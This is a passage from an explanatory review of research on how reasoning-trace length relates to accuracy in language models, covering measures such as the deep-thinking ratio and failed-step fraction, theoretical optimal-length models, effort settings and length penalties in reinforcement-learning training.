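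Other studies clearly pooled questions. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) split each model's answers to 500 MATH questions into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. The paper takes an unusually long trace as a sign that the model is struggling, but the question could also just be hard. Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84.4% right in its longest group, only a few points below its peak.

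*Know When to Stop* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily from the shortest to the longest of five length groups on AIME 2024, and concluded that the extra computation in longer traces is largely unproductive. The groups mixed answers to 30 problems, so the decline alone can't establish this. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but that the two distributions overlapped too much to tell from its length whether a single answer was right.

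### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues propose measuring what happens inside the model instead of counting tokens. A model computes each token in a stack of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional prediction after each layer. Let $D_{t,l}$ be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the provisional prediction for token $t$ at layer $l$ and the final one, which is zero when the two predictions are identical. The settling depth $c_t$ is the first layer at which $D_{t,l}$ is 0.5 or less.

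A token counts as a deep-thinking token if its prediction settles only in roughly the last 15% of the layers. For an answer of $T$ tokens from a model with $L$ layers, the deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens:

$$\text{DTR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[c_t \ge \lceil 0.85\,L\rceil\big]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, so a token must settle at layer 31 or later to count. In one of the model's answers, words such as "and" often settled early, while the results of calculations settled late.

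The deep-thinking ratio's correlation with accuracy, calculated with the same five bins, averaged 0.69, compared with 0.59 for shortness. The ratio's advantage comes entirely from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, the one setting where longer answers usually did better. Across the other seven settings, shortness averaged 0.75 and the ratio 0.68.

The ratio also depends partly on length, because $T$ is in the denominator. Chen and colleagues show two answers that GPT-OSS-120B gave to one geometry problem. The wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, and the right one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong answer therefore has about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, more than five times the roughly 710 in the right one. Chen and colleagues also found that the ratio fell at higher effort settings even though accuracy rose, and they caution that the ratio may not be comparable across models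 or settings.

Their selection test is better evidence for the ratio. They sampled 48 answers to each question and took separate majority votes among all 48, the longest half, the shortest half, and the half with the highest ratios. They calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each answer, so its full length couldn't affect the ratio.

| Model and benchmark | All answers | Longest half | Shortest half | Highest-ratio half |
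|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium), AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 86.7% | 87.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium), AIME 2024 | 92.7% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium), HMMT 2025 | 80.0% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium), GPQA-Diamond | 73.8% | 73.2% | 73.3% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 85.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
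| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 52.7% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 67.8% | 66.7% | 68.2% | 69.7% |

The highest-ratio half did at least as well as the shortest half in every row. The shortest half beat the longest half in every row, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Since this test compares answers to the same question, question difficulty can't explain the result. But the shortest half didn't reliably beat a vote among all the answers, so discarding the long ones is not always worthwhile.

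### Comparing answers to one question

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, compared traces for the same question more carefully. Ten models each produced 16 traces for each of 300 American competition problems and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Feng and colleagues dropped the questions that a model always or never got right. From each remaining trace's length, they subtracted the average length for that question, and they did the same for correctness. They then correlated these differences to see whether traces that were long for their question were also less likely to be right.

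For most models, shorter answers to the same question were more often right, in both mathematics and science. The link was most consistent on harder mathematics problems. Results were mixed on easier ones, and some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces.

Part of the link between length and accuracy could come from the sampling method. For nine of the models, the 16 traces were sampled at four different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. If a high temperature makes traces both longer and less accurate, it would create a link between length and accuracy even among answers to the same question.

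Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, found that the shortest answer is often not the most accurate. They sampled ten answers per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter models and ranked them by length. The models were DeepSeek's distilled model and DeepScaleR, which was made by training the distilled model further with reinforcement learning. On MATH, accuracy was highest for the distilled model's second-shortest answer and DeepScaleR's shortest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it was highest for the distilled model's fourth-shortest answer and DeepScaleR's second-shortest. Accuracy declined for answers longer than these.

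The limit on answer length may exaggerate this decline. Su and colleagues allowed about 8,000 tokens per answer, and wrong answers to MATH questions averaged more than 6,000, so many of them probably reached the limit before stating a result.

They also trained both models to prefer the shorter of two sampled answers, without checking whether either was right. Completions shrank by 30% to 60%, mostly because wrong answers became shorter, while accuracy fluctuated without falling much. If shortening answers made them more likely to be right, accuracy should have gone up.

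Gema and colleagues found a much steeper decline on questions they designed to distract the model. A typical prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant mathematics, and asks how many fruits there are. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. Accuracy did not fall in the same way when they told the model how much to reason. This suggests that the long answers were a symptom of distraction, although the instructions changed the reasoning length only modestly. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer.

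The choice of comparison can reverse the result. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared six reasoning models with human participants on the same items. For visual puzzles and intuitive reasoning questions, the models' wrong answers had longer traces than their right ones after Wang corrected for the item. On a relational reasoning task, the models' right answers had longer traces when Wang analysed the models alone, but shorter ones when the analysis included people. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task. Each model also answered each item only once, so the study compares different models on an item, not repeated attempts by one model.

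### Abandoned attempts

Feng and colleagues think that length is a stand-in for something else, the amount of a trace that the model spends on approaches it later gives up. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert each trace into a graph of steps and mark the steps that belong to abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is then

$$\text{FSF}=\frac{\text{number of steps in abandoned attempts}}{\text{number of all steps}}$$

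If a trace has 16 steps and 4 of them belong to an approach that the model dropped, its failed-step fraction is 0.25. The fraction doesn't depend on whether the final answer is right, so a trace with a wrong answer can have a fraction of zero if the model never drops the mistaken approach.

Traces with a lower fraction were more often right for all ten models on both sets of questions. Length and the share of text spent on checking and restating predicted correctness less consistently. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, traces with more checking were more often right in mathematics.

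In a selection test, Feng and colleagues had each model produce 64 answers per question and picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On AIME 2025, this raised accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random pick. Picking the shortest answer also helped most models, though by less, and it did not help GPT-OSS-120B. The test shows only that the fraction is good at predicting which answers are right. Feng and colleagues call the result causal evidence, but choosing an answer doesn't change how the model produced it.

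A second experiment did change the reasoning. It used 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, each cut off just after an abandoned attempt. The model then continued eight times from each of three versions of the trace: one with the attempt left in, one with it removed, and one with a short summary in its place.

| Model and attempt | Left in | Removed | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
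| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the attempt raised the chance of a right answer by 8 to 14 percentage points. In three of the four cases, the summary kept more than 80% of that gain. So the harm seems to come mostly from the long text of the failed attempt, since telling a model that an approach failed usually lowers its accuracy only slightly. But every trace in this experiment had ended in a wrong answer. Abandoned attempts in successful traces may be less harmful, and some may have helped the model find the approach that worked.

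Right and wrong traces of similar length also differ in content. *Know When to Stop* found more unproductive self-reflection in wrong traces than in right ones of about the same length. In Wang's visual puzzles, wrong traces contained more hedging words, such as "wait" and "hmm", than right ones after a correction for length.

### Same plan, different length

If abandoned attempts and poor choices of approach explain why long answers fail more often, length should matter little once the approach is fixed. To test this, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled many answers to each question from 25 models and looked for pairs in which one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other but followed the same plan. They masked the numbers in both answers, and a judge model then decided whether the plans matched. The pairs came from the model's own samples,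 so nobody had to rewrite an answer to change its length.

In the raw samples, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252 for the model Qwen3-4B. In the same-plan pairs, the association shrank to about zero. Each pair shares both a question and a plan, so the change could be partly because question difficulty no longer confounds the comparison.

The table gives the accuracy of the longer answers minus that of the shorter ones on 500 MATH questions, in percentage points. The second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rechecked the pairs that could affect the result.

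| Models | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 | −2.4 |

The first row covers 13 reasoning models for the first judge and 14 for the second, including Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Longer answers from these models were right about half a percentage point less often (an effect of −0.005), which is too small a difference to matter in practice.

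Longer answers were more often right in two cases. One was the family of smaller models that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Other teams' models with the same base, teacher and training recipe did not show this pattern, so Wang and Reid attribute it to a quirk of DeepSeek's released weights. The other was GSM8K, where two models without reasoning training were 4.6 and 7.9 points more accurate when their answers were longer. The results for such models on MATH are less settled, because the estimate changed sign with the second judge.

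Wang and Reid compared pairs in which only the longer answer was right with pairs in which only the shorter one was, to find out what the useful extra tokens contained. A labelling model that did not know the outcomes classified the extra text. Elaboration and restatement were about equally common in both kinds of pair. In the DeepSeek models, checking a result or plugging it back into the problem was more common when only the longer answer was right. In the independently trained models, general checking was also more common in those pairs. These are correlations, but they suggest that extra text helps when the model uses it to catch mistakes.

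Wang and Reid also rewrote traces in a short and a long style, masked the numbers, and had models complete the answer from each version. The longer style usually raised accuracy, typically by 1 to 4 points. In a related test, they padded short traces with fluent text that contained no reasoning, and accuracy stayed close to that of the short version, so extra tokens alone did not help. This is weaker evidence than the same-plan pairs because rewritten traces differ from what the models would write themselves.

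Comparing only answers that follow the same plan leaves out the choice of plan, which is part of reasoning. A model adding the numbers from 1 to 100 might sometimes pair them and finish quickly, and at other times add them one by one and make a mistake. Its short answers would be right more often because they follow a better plan, but a same-plan comparison would miss this advantage because it would never match the two kinds of answer. It probably also leaves out many pairs in which only one answer contains a long abandoned attempt. The near-zero result therefore means that spelling out a given plan at greater length makes little difference. It doesn't show whether shorter answers tend to follow better plans, so someone choosing between two answers may still do well to pick the shorter one.

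### Questions the model solves some of the time

Length and accuracy are linked mainly in a small share of questions. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sampled 64 answers per question from three Qwen3 models on GSM8K and 500 MATH questions. They grouped the questions by how often the model solved them and compared each answer's length with the average length of right answers to the same question. On questions a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below that average and was lower for shorter or longer answers. Accuracy was high at nearly every length on easier questions and low at every length on harder ones.

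This pattern is partly unavoidable. Accuracy can't vary with length on a question that a model always or never solves, and 72% to 94% of the questions in the easy group had only right answers. Still, the pattern shows how rarely length can make a difference. In the counts He and colleagues report, only 2% to 7% of the questions fell in the middle group, depending on the model and benchmark.

Whether shorter or longer answers are more accurate also varies between questions and is hard to measure from a few samples. He et al. split 16 answers to a question into a shorter and a longer half and checked which was more accurate. When one half was more accurate, repeating the comparison on a random 8 of the 16 answers gave the same result only about 74% of the time. They use this comparison in a training method called CARE, which rewards longer answers to a question when the longer half is more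 accurate and shorter answers when the shorter half is.

They also trained models with a reward that always favoured short answers. For a notable share of the questions that the untrained model solved 25% to 50% of the time, answers became shorter and accuracy improved. But later in one run, the average length rose again despite this reward, mainly because wrong answers grew longer.

### Early wrong turns

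Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, sampled 128 answers per problem from two models and found that longer answers were less often right, both overall and within individual problems. When they read answers of different lengths to the same problem, the long ones typically contained an early critical mistake, such as a wrong approach or too much analysis of the problem's assumptions. The model kept writing but rarely recovered.

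They tested this by cutting wrong answers off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length, having the model continue from there, and comparing its accuracy with that of a fresh start. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time from scratch but 30% from a given opening, the relative drop is 50%. For most wrong answers, accuracy had already dropped significantly when the model continued from the first 20%, and the drops became larger as the opening got longer.

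This is good evidence that a bad start lowers the chance of success. The evidence that a bad start also makes answers long is weaker, since it comes mainly from reading examples. The test used only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often correct answers start badly and recover.

Feng and colleagues found almost no link between correctness and how early the first abandoned attempt came. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other study's finding that early mistakes matter, because Feng and colleagues measured attempts that the model dropped, and an early mistake may go undetected until the end.

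*Re²* also presents a method for training models to drop a bad attempt and start again. The share of answers with a restart rose from 0.5% to over 30%, and accuracy improved more than with ordinary training on the same budget. A restart adds text, so the improvement can't come from brevity alone.

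## Do models that write shorter answers score higher on benchmarks?

Models that write shorter answers do not consistently score higher. When researchers train the same model several times and vary only how strongly they discourage length, the version with a middling answer length often scores best. When a user raises a model's effort setting, the model writes more and usually scores higher, but the gains soon shrink. Across different models, the more capable ones have tended to write more. These comparisons use averages for whole models, so they are consistent with the finding that a model's shorter answers to a given question are more often right.

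### Why a middle length might be best

If a model gets each step of its reasoning right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the answer, then a 20-step answer is right about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$) and a 50-step answer about 61% of the time ($0.99^{50}$). But solving the same problem in fewer steps makes each step larger and harder to get right, so the shortest possible answer may not be the most accurate.

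Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, turned this trade-off into a formula. If a model solves a problem with $T$ operations, such as additions, in $N$ equal steps, the chance of a right answer is

$$A(N)=\alpha\,\big[(1-\sigma)(1-E)\big]^N,\qquad \sigma=\frac{T}{C},\qquad E=\frac{T}{N M}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the chance of setting up a step wrongly, for example by picking the wrong numbers, and $E$ is the chance of working it out wrongly. $M$ is the model's capability, $C$ is the hardest problem training prepared it for, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Smaller steps lower $E$ but not $\sigma$, so every extra step adds a fixed risk.

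The table applies the formula to a problem with 24 additions. The numbers are invented, with $\sigma$ set to 1% and $\alpha$ to 1.

| Steps | Accuracy of weaker model ($M=24$) | Accuracy of stronger model ($M=48$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.5% | 55.1% |
| 4 | 30.4% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 31.7% | 55.1% |
| 16 | 30.3% | 51.2% |
| 50 | 22.0% | 36.6% |

The weaker model does best with about 8 steps and the stronger one with about 4. If the problem has 48 additions instead, the weaker model's best number of steps rises to about 11, and each step covers about four additions instead of three. Wu and colleagues proved that the best number of steps always rises with difficulty and falls with capability under this formula. For more general error rates, they proved this only for a lower bound on the best number of steps.

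The peak in the table is quite flat. The weaker model loses less than two percentage points if it uses 4 or 16 steps instead of 8, so even a large change in length can have little effect on the score.

The formula also assumes that the model never recovers from a wrong step. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as further ways of dividing up a problem and don't model them separately. If a model can catch its mistakes, extra steps harm its accuracy less, and it may use some of those steps to catch them.

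### Measuring the best length

To test these predictions, Wu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the hardest MATH questions. They varied the solutions' length by showing the models simple, medium or complex worked examples, and sampled 60 solutions per question. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for the smallest model and 4 for the largest.

They also found that harder questions, measured by the share of wrong answers, had longer best lengths. The correlation was 0.57 for the smallest model and between 0.30 and 0.47 for four others. These correlations are uncertain because the 60 solutions were spread over many lengths, with only a few at each. On a hard question, a single long solution that happened to be correct could determine which length looks best.

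Wu and colleagues measured length in steps, counting each line of text as a step, rather than in tokens. They argue that a token count is a poor measure of the complexity of reasoning, because steps may get shorter as their number grows. Their finding that stronger models do best with fewer steps therefore doesn't show that stronger models do best with fewer tokens.

In a cleaner, controlled experiment, they trained small GPT-2 models on addition problems, with a special token that set how many additions each step performed. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate number of steps. This best number was higher for harder problems and lower for models with more layers. A six-layer model trained only on solutions of the best length beat a nine-layer model trained on mixed lengths.

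The idea can also help choose among sampled answers. Wu and colleagues grouped the answers to each question by length, kept the three groups whose answers agreed most, and took a majority vote among those. For both models they tried, this beat a vote among all the answers on 100 science questions from GPQA.

### Does reinforcement learning find the best length?

Wu and colleagues studied a theoretical model that only chooses among several answer lengths and earns a reward whenever it is right. They proved that gradual training on this reward ends with the model always choosing the most accurate length.

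They tested this by training a GPT-2 model with PPO on problems with 24 additions. The model had learned five solution lengths in equal shares:

| Steps in the solution | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 95% | 94% | 89% | 68% |

Over 40 training steps, the model increasingly chose the five-step solution. Five steps was the most accurate length but also the shortest, so the experiment can't show whether training would have stopped at a middle length if shorter solutions had been available.

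In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on programming problems. As accuracy rose, the average completion became shorter than before training. They saw this as a "simplicity bias", a tendency toward shorter reasoning in more capable models. But GRPO usually divides each answer's loss by its length, which also favours short correct answers, so the loss function may explain part of the decrease.

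In the later conference version, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the effect more neutrally, as training that adjusts length to suit the task and model. This description also fits DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A model that starts by writing too little should write more as it improves, and one that starts by writing too much should write less. But since the theory allows length to rise or fall, a length curve supports it only if someone has measured the best length separately.

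### Training the same model to different lengths

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* provides the most direct evidence on completion length. The researchers trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base many times each, varying only the method and strength of length control.

Their main method subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

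$$\text{reward}=\mathbb{1}[\text{right}]-\beta\times\text{length}\times\max\!\left(\text{accuracy},\tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

The first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, "accuracy" is how often the model currently solves the question, and $G$ is the number of answers sampled. The penalty is stronger on questions the model solves more often. Setting $\beta=0$ removes the penalty, and raising $\beta$ makes the trained model write shorter answers. For the distilled model, the researchers also tried two other ways of favouring short right answers.

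All three models were tested on four mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500). The distilled model was also trained on programming problems and tested on two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP+.

The distilled model scored best at a middle length on all six benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with completions of about 6,600 tokens. The version trained without a penalty wrote completions of more than 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5%.

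The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, whose unpenalized version matched or slightly outperformed the best penalized one. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers suggest that even the longest completions were below the best length for such hard problems. That explanation would fit Wu and colleagues' theory, but accuracy would also keep rising if no peak existed.

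Too little training doesn't explain the lower scores of the distilled model's versions that write the shortest answers. Versions that write less process less text in the same number of training steps, but they also finish each step sooner. When the researchers compared versions after 576 GPU-hours of training instead, those with the shortest answers still scored lower.

The second check doubled the limit on answer length during testing from about 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy still fell at the longest lengths, and most completions that had exceeded the old limit exceeded the new one too. The researchers conclude that truncation is not the main cause of the drop. Raising the limit would indeed not fix most of these answers, but a completion that never finishes still counts as wrong, so runaway completions could account for part of the drop. The researchers didn't run this check on Qwen3-4B-Base,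 which lost five points on AIME 2024.

In preliminary runs, completion length and accuracy fell together. The program that sampled answers and the program that trained the model assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same tokens. When the researchers switched to one update per batch of samples, length rose steadily and accuracy stayed stable. The shorter completions in the earlier runs were thus a symptom of unstable training.

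### Why the most common answer kept improving

The researchers also looked at how a model's answers to the same question vary. They sampled many answers to each question and found the most common one, called the mode. **Mode accuracy** is the share of questions whose most common answer is right. **Mode leakage** is the average share of samples that give some other answer:

$$\text{mode leakage}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-p_q\right)$$

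$Q$ is the set of questions, and $p_q$ is the share of samples that give the most common answer to question $q$. For code, the researchers counted two programs as the same answer if they produced the same outputs on a set of test inputs.

As completions got longer, mode accuracy usually kept rising even where the accuracy of single samples levelled off or fell. An invented example with two questions and ten samples for each shows how this can happen:

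| | Version with shorter answers | Version with longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 9 right, 1 wrong | 7 right, 3 wrong |
| Second question | 3 right, 6 with the same wrong answer, 1 with another | 4 right, 6 with different wrong answers |
| Accuracy of single samples | 60% | 55% |
| Mode accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 25% | 45% |

The version with longer answers does worse on the first question, but the right answer is still the most common one. On the second question, it is right only once more than the other version, but this is enough to make the right answer the most common because the wrong answers are no longer the same.

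The results followed this pattern at long lengths, where mode accuracy and mode leakage both rose. In several settings, leakage was also high at very short lengths. Mode accuracy was low at those lengths, which suggests that leakage was high because the model had not settled on any answer.

The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. A middle length may suit a single answer, while longer completions may suit a majority vote. Voting also uses more tokens when each answer is longer, so a fair comparison would keep the total number of tokens equal by sampling more answers from the version that writes shorter ones.

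It is less clear why single samples differ from the most common answer more often when completions are long. The model may have more chances to abandon a right answer. Unfinished completions may also contribute, since they contain no final answer and so cannot match the most common one.

### More effort, smaller gains

Many models now let the user choose how much the model writes. According to *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), the GPT-5.6 family, which OpenAI released in July 2026, has three sizes with roughly five or six effort settings each. A benchmark score for such a model means little unless the effort setting is reported with it.

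Tang and colleagues gave Ring-Zero three settings in its last stage of training. They sorted the training questions by difficulty into three groups, each with its own generation cap and instructions to the model. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, the settings scored as follows:

| Setting | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% | 54.1% |
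| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% | 70.8% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 72.7% |

Going from low to medium adds about 5,700 tokens and 22 percentage points on AIME 2026. Going from medium to high adds about 12,700 tokens but only 0.6 points. On the harder HMMT problems, going from medium to high adds 4.3 points.

The settings differ in more than length. The low setting allows only about 4,000 tokens, so some of its answers probably hit the limit before they were finished. Before it had effort settings, Ring-Zero scored 92.5% on AIME 2026, which is higher than its later score at high effort. Tang and colleagues attribute this drop partly to interference from training on the two shorter settings and partly to a lack of good training data with very long reasoning.

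Commercial models show similar diminishing returns. In September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings. Total output rose from 13.1 million tokens at the lowest setting to 143.7 million at the highest, while the score rose from 58 to 66. The second-highest setting scored 65 and cost $2.72 per task, compared with $3.76 for the highest.

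Extra reasoning can help less outside mathematics. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,555 questions about videos of indoor scenes. GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% by default and 72.1% at high effort, but the researchers found that reasoning stopped improving beyond a moderate budget. Versions of the open model Qwen3-VL trained to reason at length scored lower than versions without this training at all four sizes tested, for example 57.9% against 60.7% at the largest size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning skills learned on mathematics did not transfer well to these questions.

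### Comparing models on problems they all solve

Tang and colleagues base their claim that Ring-Zero uses tokens efficiently on the AIME problems that all five compared models solved, where it averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as any of the others. This measure leaves out every problem that even one model got wrong, so the remaining problems are mostly the easier ones. Suppose two models each write 6,000 tokens on easy problems, but one writes 20,000 on hard problems and the other 60,000. If one of the five models fails on the hard problems, those problems are excluded and the two would score the same.

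Ring-Zero's low token count is also partly a result of its training. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and kept the shortest correct one. They then had the model remove any parts it judged redundant, and trained the base model on the results. A model trained to imitate its own shortest answers will write less whether or not its reasoning has become more direct.

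Ring-Zero wrote the shortest answers but did not have the highest score. Its best result on AIME 2026 was 93.2%, compared with 96.4% for Kimi K2.6, 95.3% for GLM-5.1 and 89.8% for MiniMax M2.7.

### Do abler models write less?

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, found that more capable models wrote longer reasoning traces on MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and that the link was stronger on the harder benchmarks. They tested more than 80 open models of up to 32 billion parameters with two styles of prompt, and kept 138 sets of results.

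Their method comes from the statistics of school tests, where the time a student takes can add information to the score. It estimates an ability $\theta_i$ and a speed $\tau_i$ for each model $i$:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves question } j)=\Phi(a_j\theta_i+b_j),\qquad \log(\text{length}_{ij})\sim N(\omega_j-\varphi_j\tau_i,\ \lambda_j)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns any number into a probability. The other symbols describe the question, including how easy it is ($b_j$) and how much text it usually takes ($\omega_j$). A slow model is one that writes a lot. The estimated correlation between ability and speed was strongly negative on every benchmark.

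Because of this correlation, the method treats a long trace as evidence of ability. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking solved 15 problems with an average of 5,168 tokens, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct solved 14 with an average of 5,922. The method still ranked the Instruct model higher. Length doesn't always decide the ranking, though. Qwen3-32B also solved 14 problems and averaged 8,333 tokens, but it ranked below both.

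When Xu and colleagues predicted whether models would solve questions held back from the analysis, adding length cut the average error from 0.269 to 0.183. But this doesn't show that writing more makes a model better. The collection included both models trained to reason at length and ordinary ones, so length may partly have indicated which kind a model was. Xu and colleagues also stopped every trace at 10,240 tokens, which probably cut off the output of some of the models that write the most. A developer could exploit a ranking that uses length by training a model to pad its answers.

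Newer commercial models don't necessarily write less either. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest setting, used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as its predecessor, Fable 5. Artificial Analysis calculates tokens per task by dividing a model's total output by the number of tasks, so the figure combines easy and hard tasks, and right and wrong answers.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, avoided this mixing by counting only correct answers to problems of a known size. They tested five of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four simple tasks: adding numbers, checking brackets, finding an item in a list, and deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. The problems had between 2 and 500 elements, and those with more elements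 were harder.

Laber and colleagues found that the chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially as problems got larger, but more slowly for larger models. They measured this with a characteristic problem size, which is larger when accuracy falls more slowly. For addition, this size was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the characteristic size by about 1.6.

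Correct answers also got longer as problems grew. In the list task, doubling the length of the list made correct answers about 43% to 48% longer. But larger models did not consistently write shorter correct answers. As model size increased, correct answers may have become slightly longer on the bracket task and slightly shorter on the odd-or-even task.

These results don't rule out a sizeable difference. In the list task, Laber and colleagues estimated that answer length is proportional to parameter count raised to the power −0.03, with a 95% credible interval from −0.32 to 0.25. Across the full range of model sizes, that interval is consistent with the largest model's answers being from about 70% shorter than the smallest model's to 2.6 times as long.

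All five models also learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so they may well have learned to produce answers of similar length. Laber and colleagues suggest two other reasons: each task needs a certain number of operations whatever the size of the model, and ordinary training doesn't reward saving tokens.

Wu and colleagues found that larger models do best with fewer steps, which is compatible with Laber and colleagues' results. Wu and colleagues encouraged each model to write solutions of different lengths and looked for the most accurate, while Laber and colleagues measured what the models wrote without such encouragement. A larger model may be able to solve a problem in fewer steps and still write as much as a smaller one.

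## When completions get shorter during training, what has been removed?

Experiments have found that completions can get shorter because the model stops repeating itself or because it stops doing something useful. In several, completions shrank by half or more while accuracy rose, so the model hadn't needed much of the missing text. Stronger cuts removed reasoning the model did need, and the damage often showed on some benchmarks but not others.

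### Six things that can disappear

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. These invented traces show six ways the model's completion could get shorter.

| What disappears | Longer trace | Shorter trace |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated checks and restatements | 33 multiples of 3, 20 of 5, 6 of both. 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Let me check: 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. So it is 47. | 33 multiples of 3, 20 of 5, 6 of both. 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. |
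| Wordiness | First I will count the multiples of 3, and I find that there are 33 of them. Next I will count the multiples of 5 ... | 3s: 33. 5s: 20. Both: 6. 47. |
| Useful checking | 33 + 20 = 53. Wait, that counts 15 twice, and five other numbers too. 53 − 6 = 47. | 33 + 20 = 53. |
| Other approaches | I will list them: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 ... This is slow and I may miss some. Counting multiples instead gives 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. | I will list them: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 ... That makes 45. |
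| Written steps | 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. | 47 (after unwritten working) |
| Reasoning | 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. | 47 (a lucky guess) |

Removing repeated checks and restatements is the only cut that clearly preserves all the essential reasoning, because every step and its support are still there. The less wordy trace also keeps the steps, but a reader has to work out what "Both: 6" means. Without the useful check or the second approach, the model gets this question wrong, although it may still get easier ones right.

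The last two shorter traces look identical, but changing the question can help tell them apart. If the range is 1 to 200, a model that works out the answer internally should give 93, while a model that guesses probably won't.

### Trimming unusually long right answers

One of the largest cuts in completion length comes from *Anti-Length Shift* by Wu and colleagues, who trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with GRPO and trimmed a few of the sampled answers during training. On AIME 2024, the average completion fell from 15,498 tokens to 5,151, while accuracy rose from 30.0% to 52.2%. On MATH-500, the average fell from 5,483 tokens to 1,423, and accuracy rose from 84.0% to 89.9%.

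The method trims an answer only if all 32 sampled answers to the question are right. It calculates a cutoff from the mean length $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of those answers:

$$T=\mu+3\sigma$$

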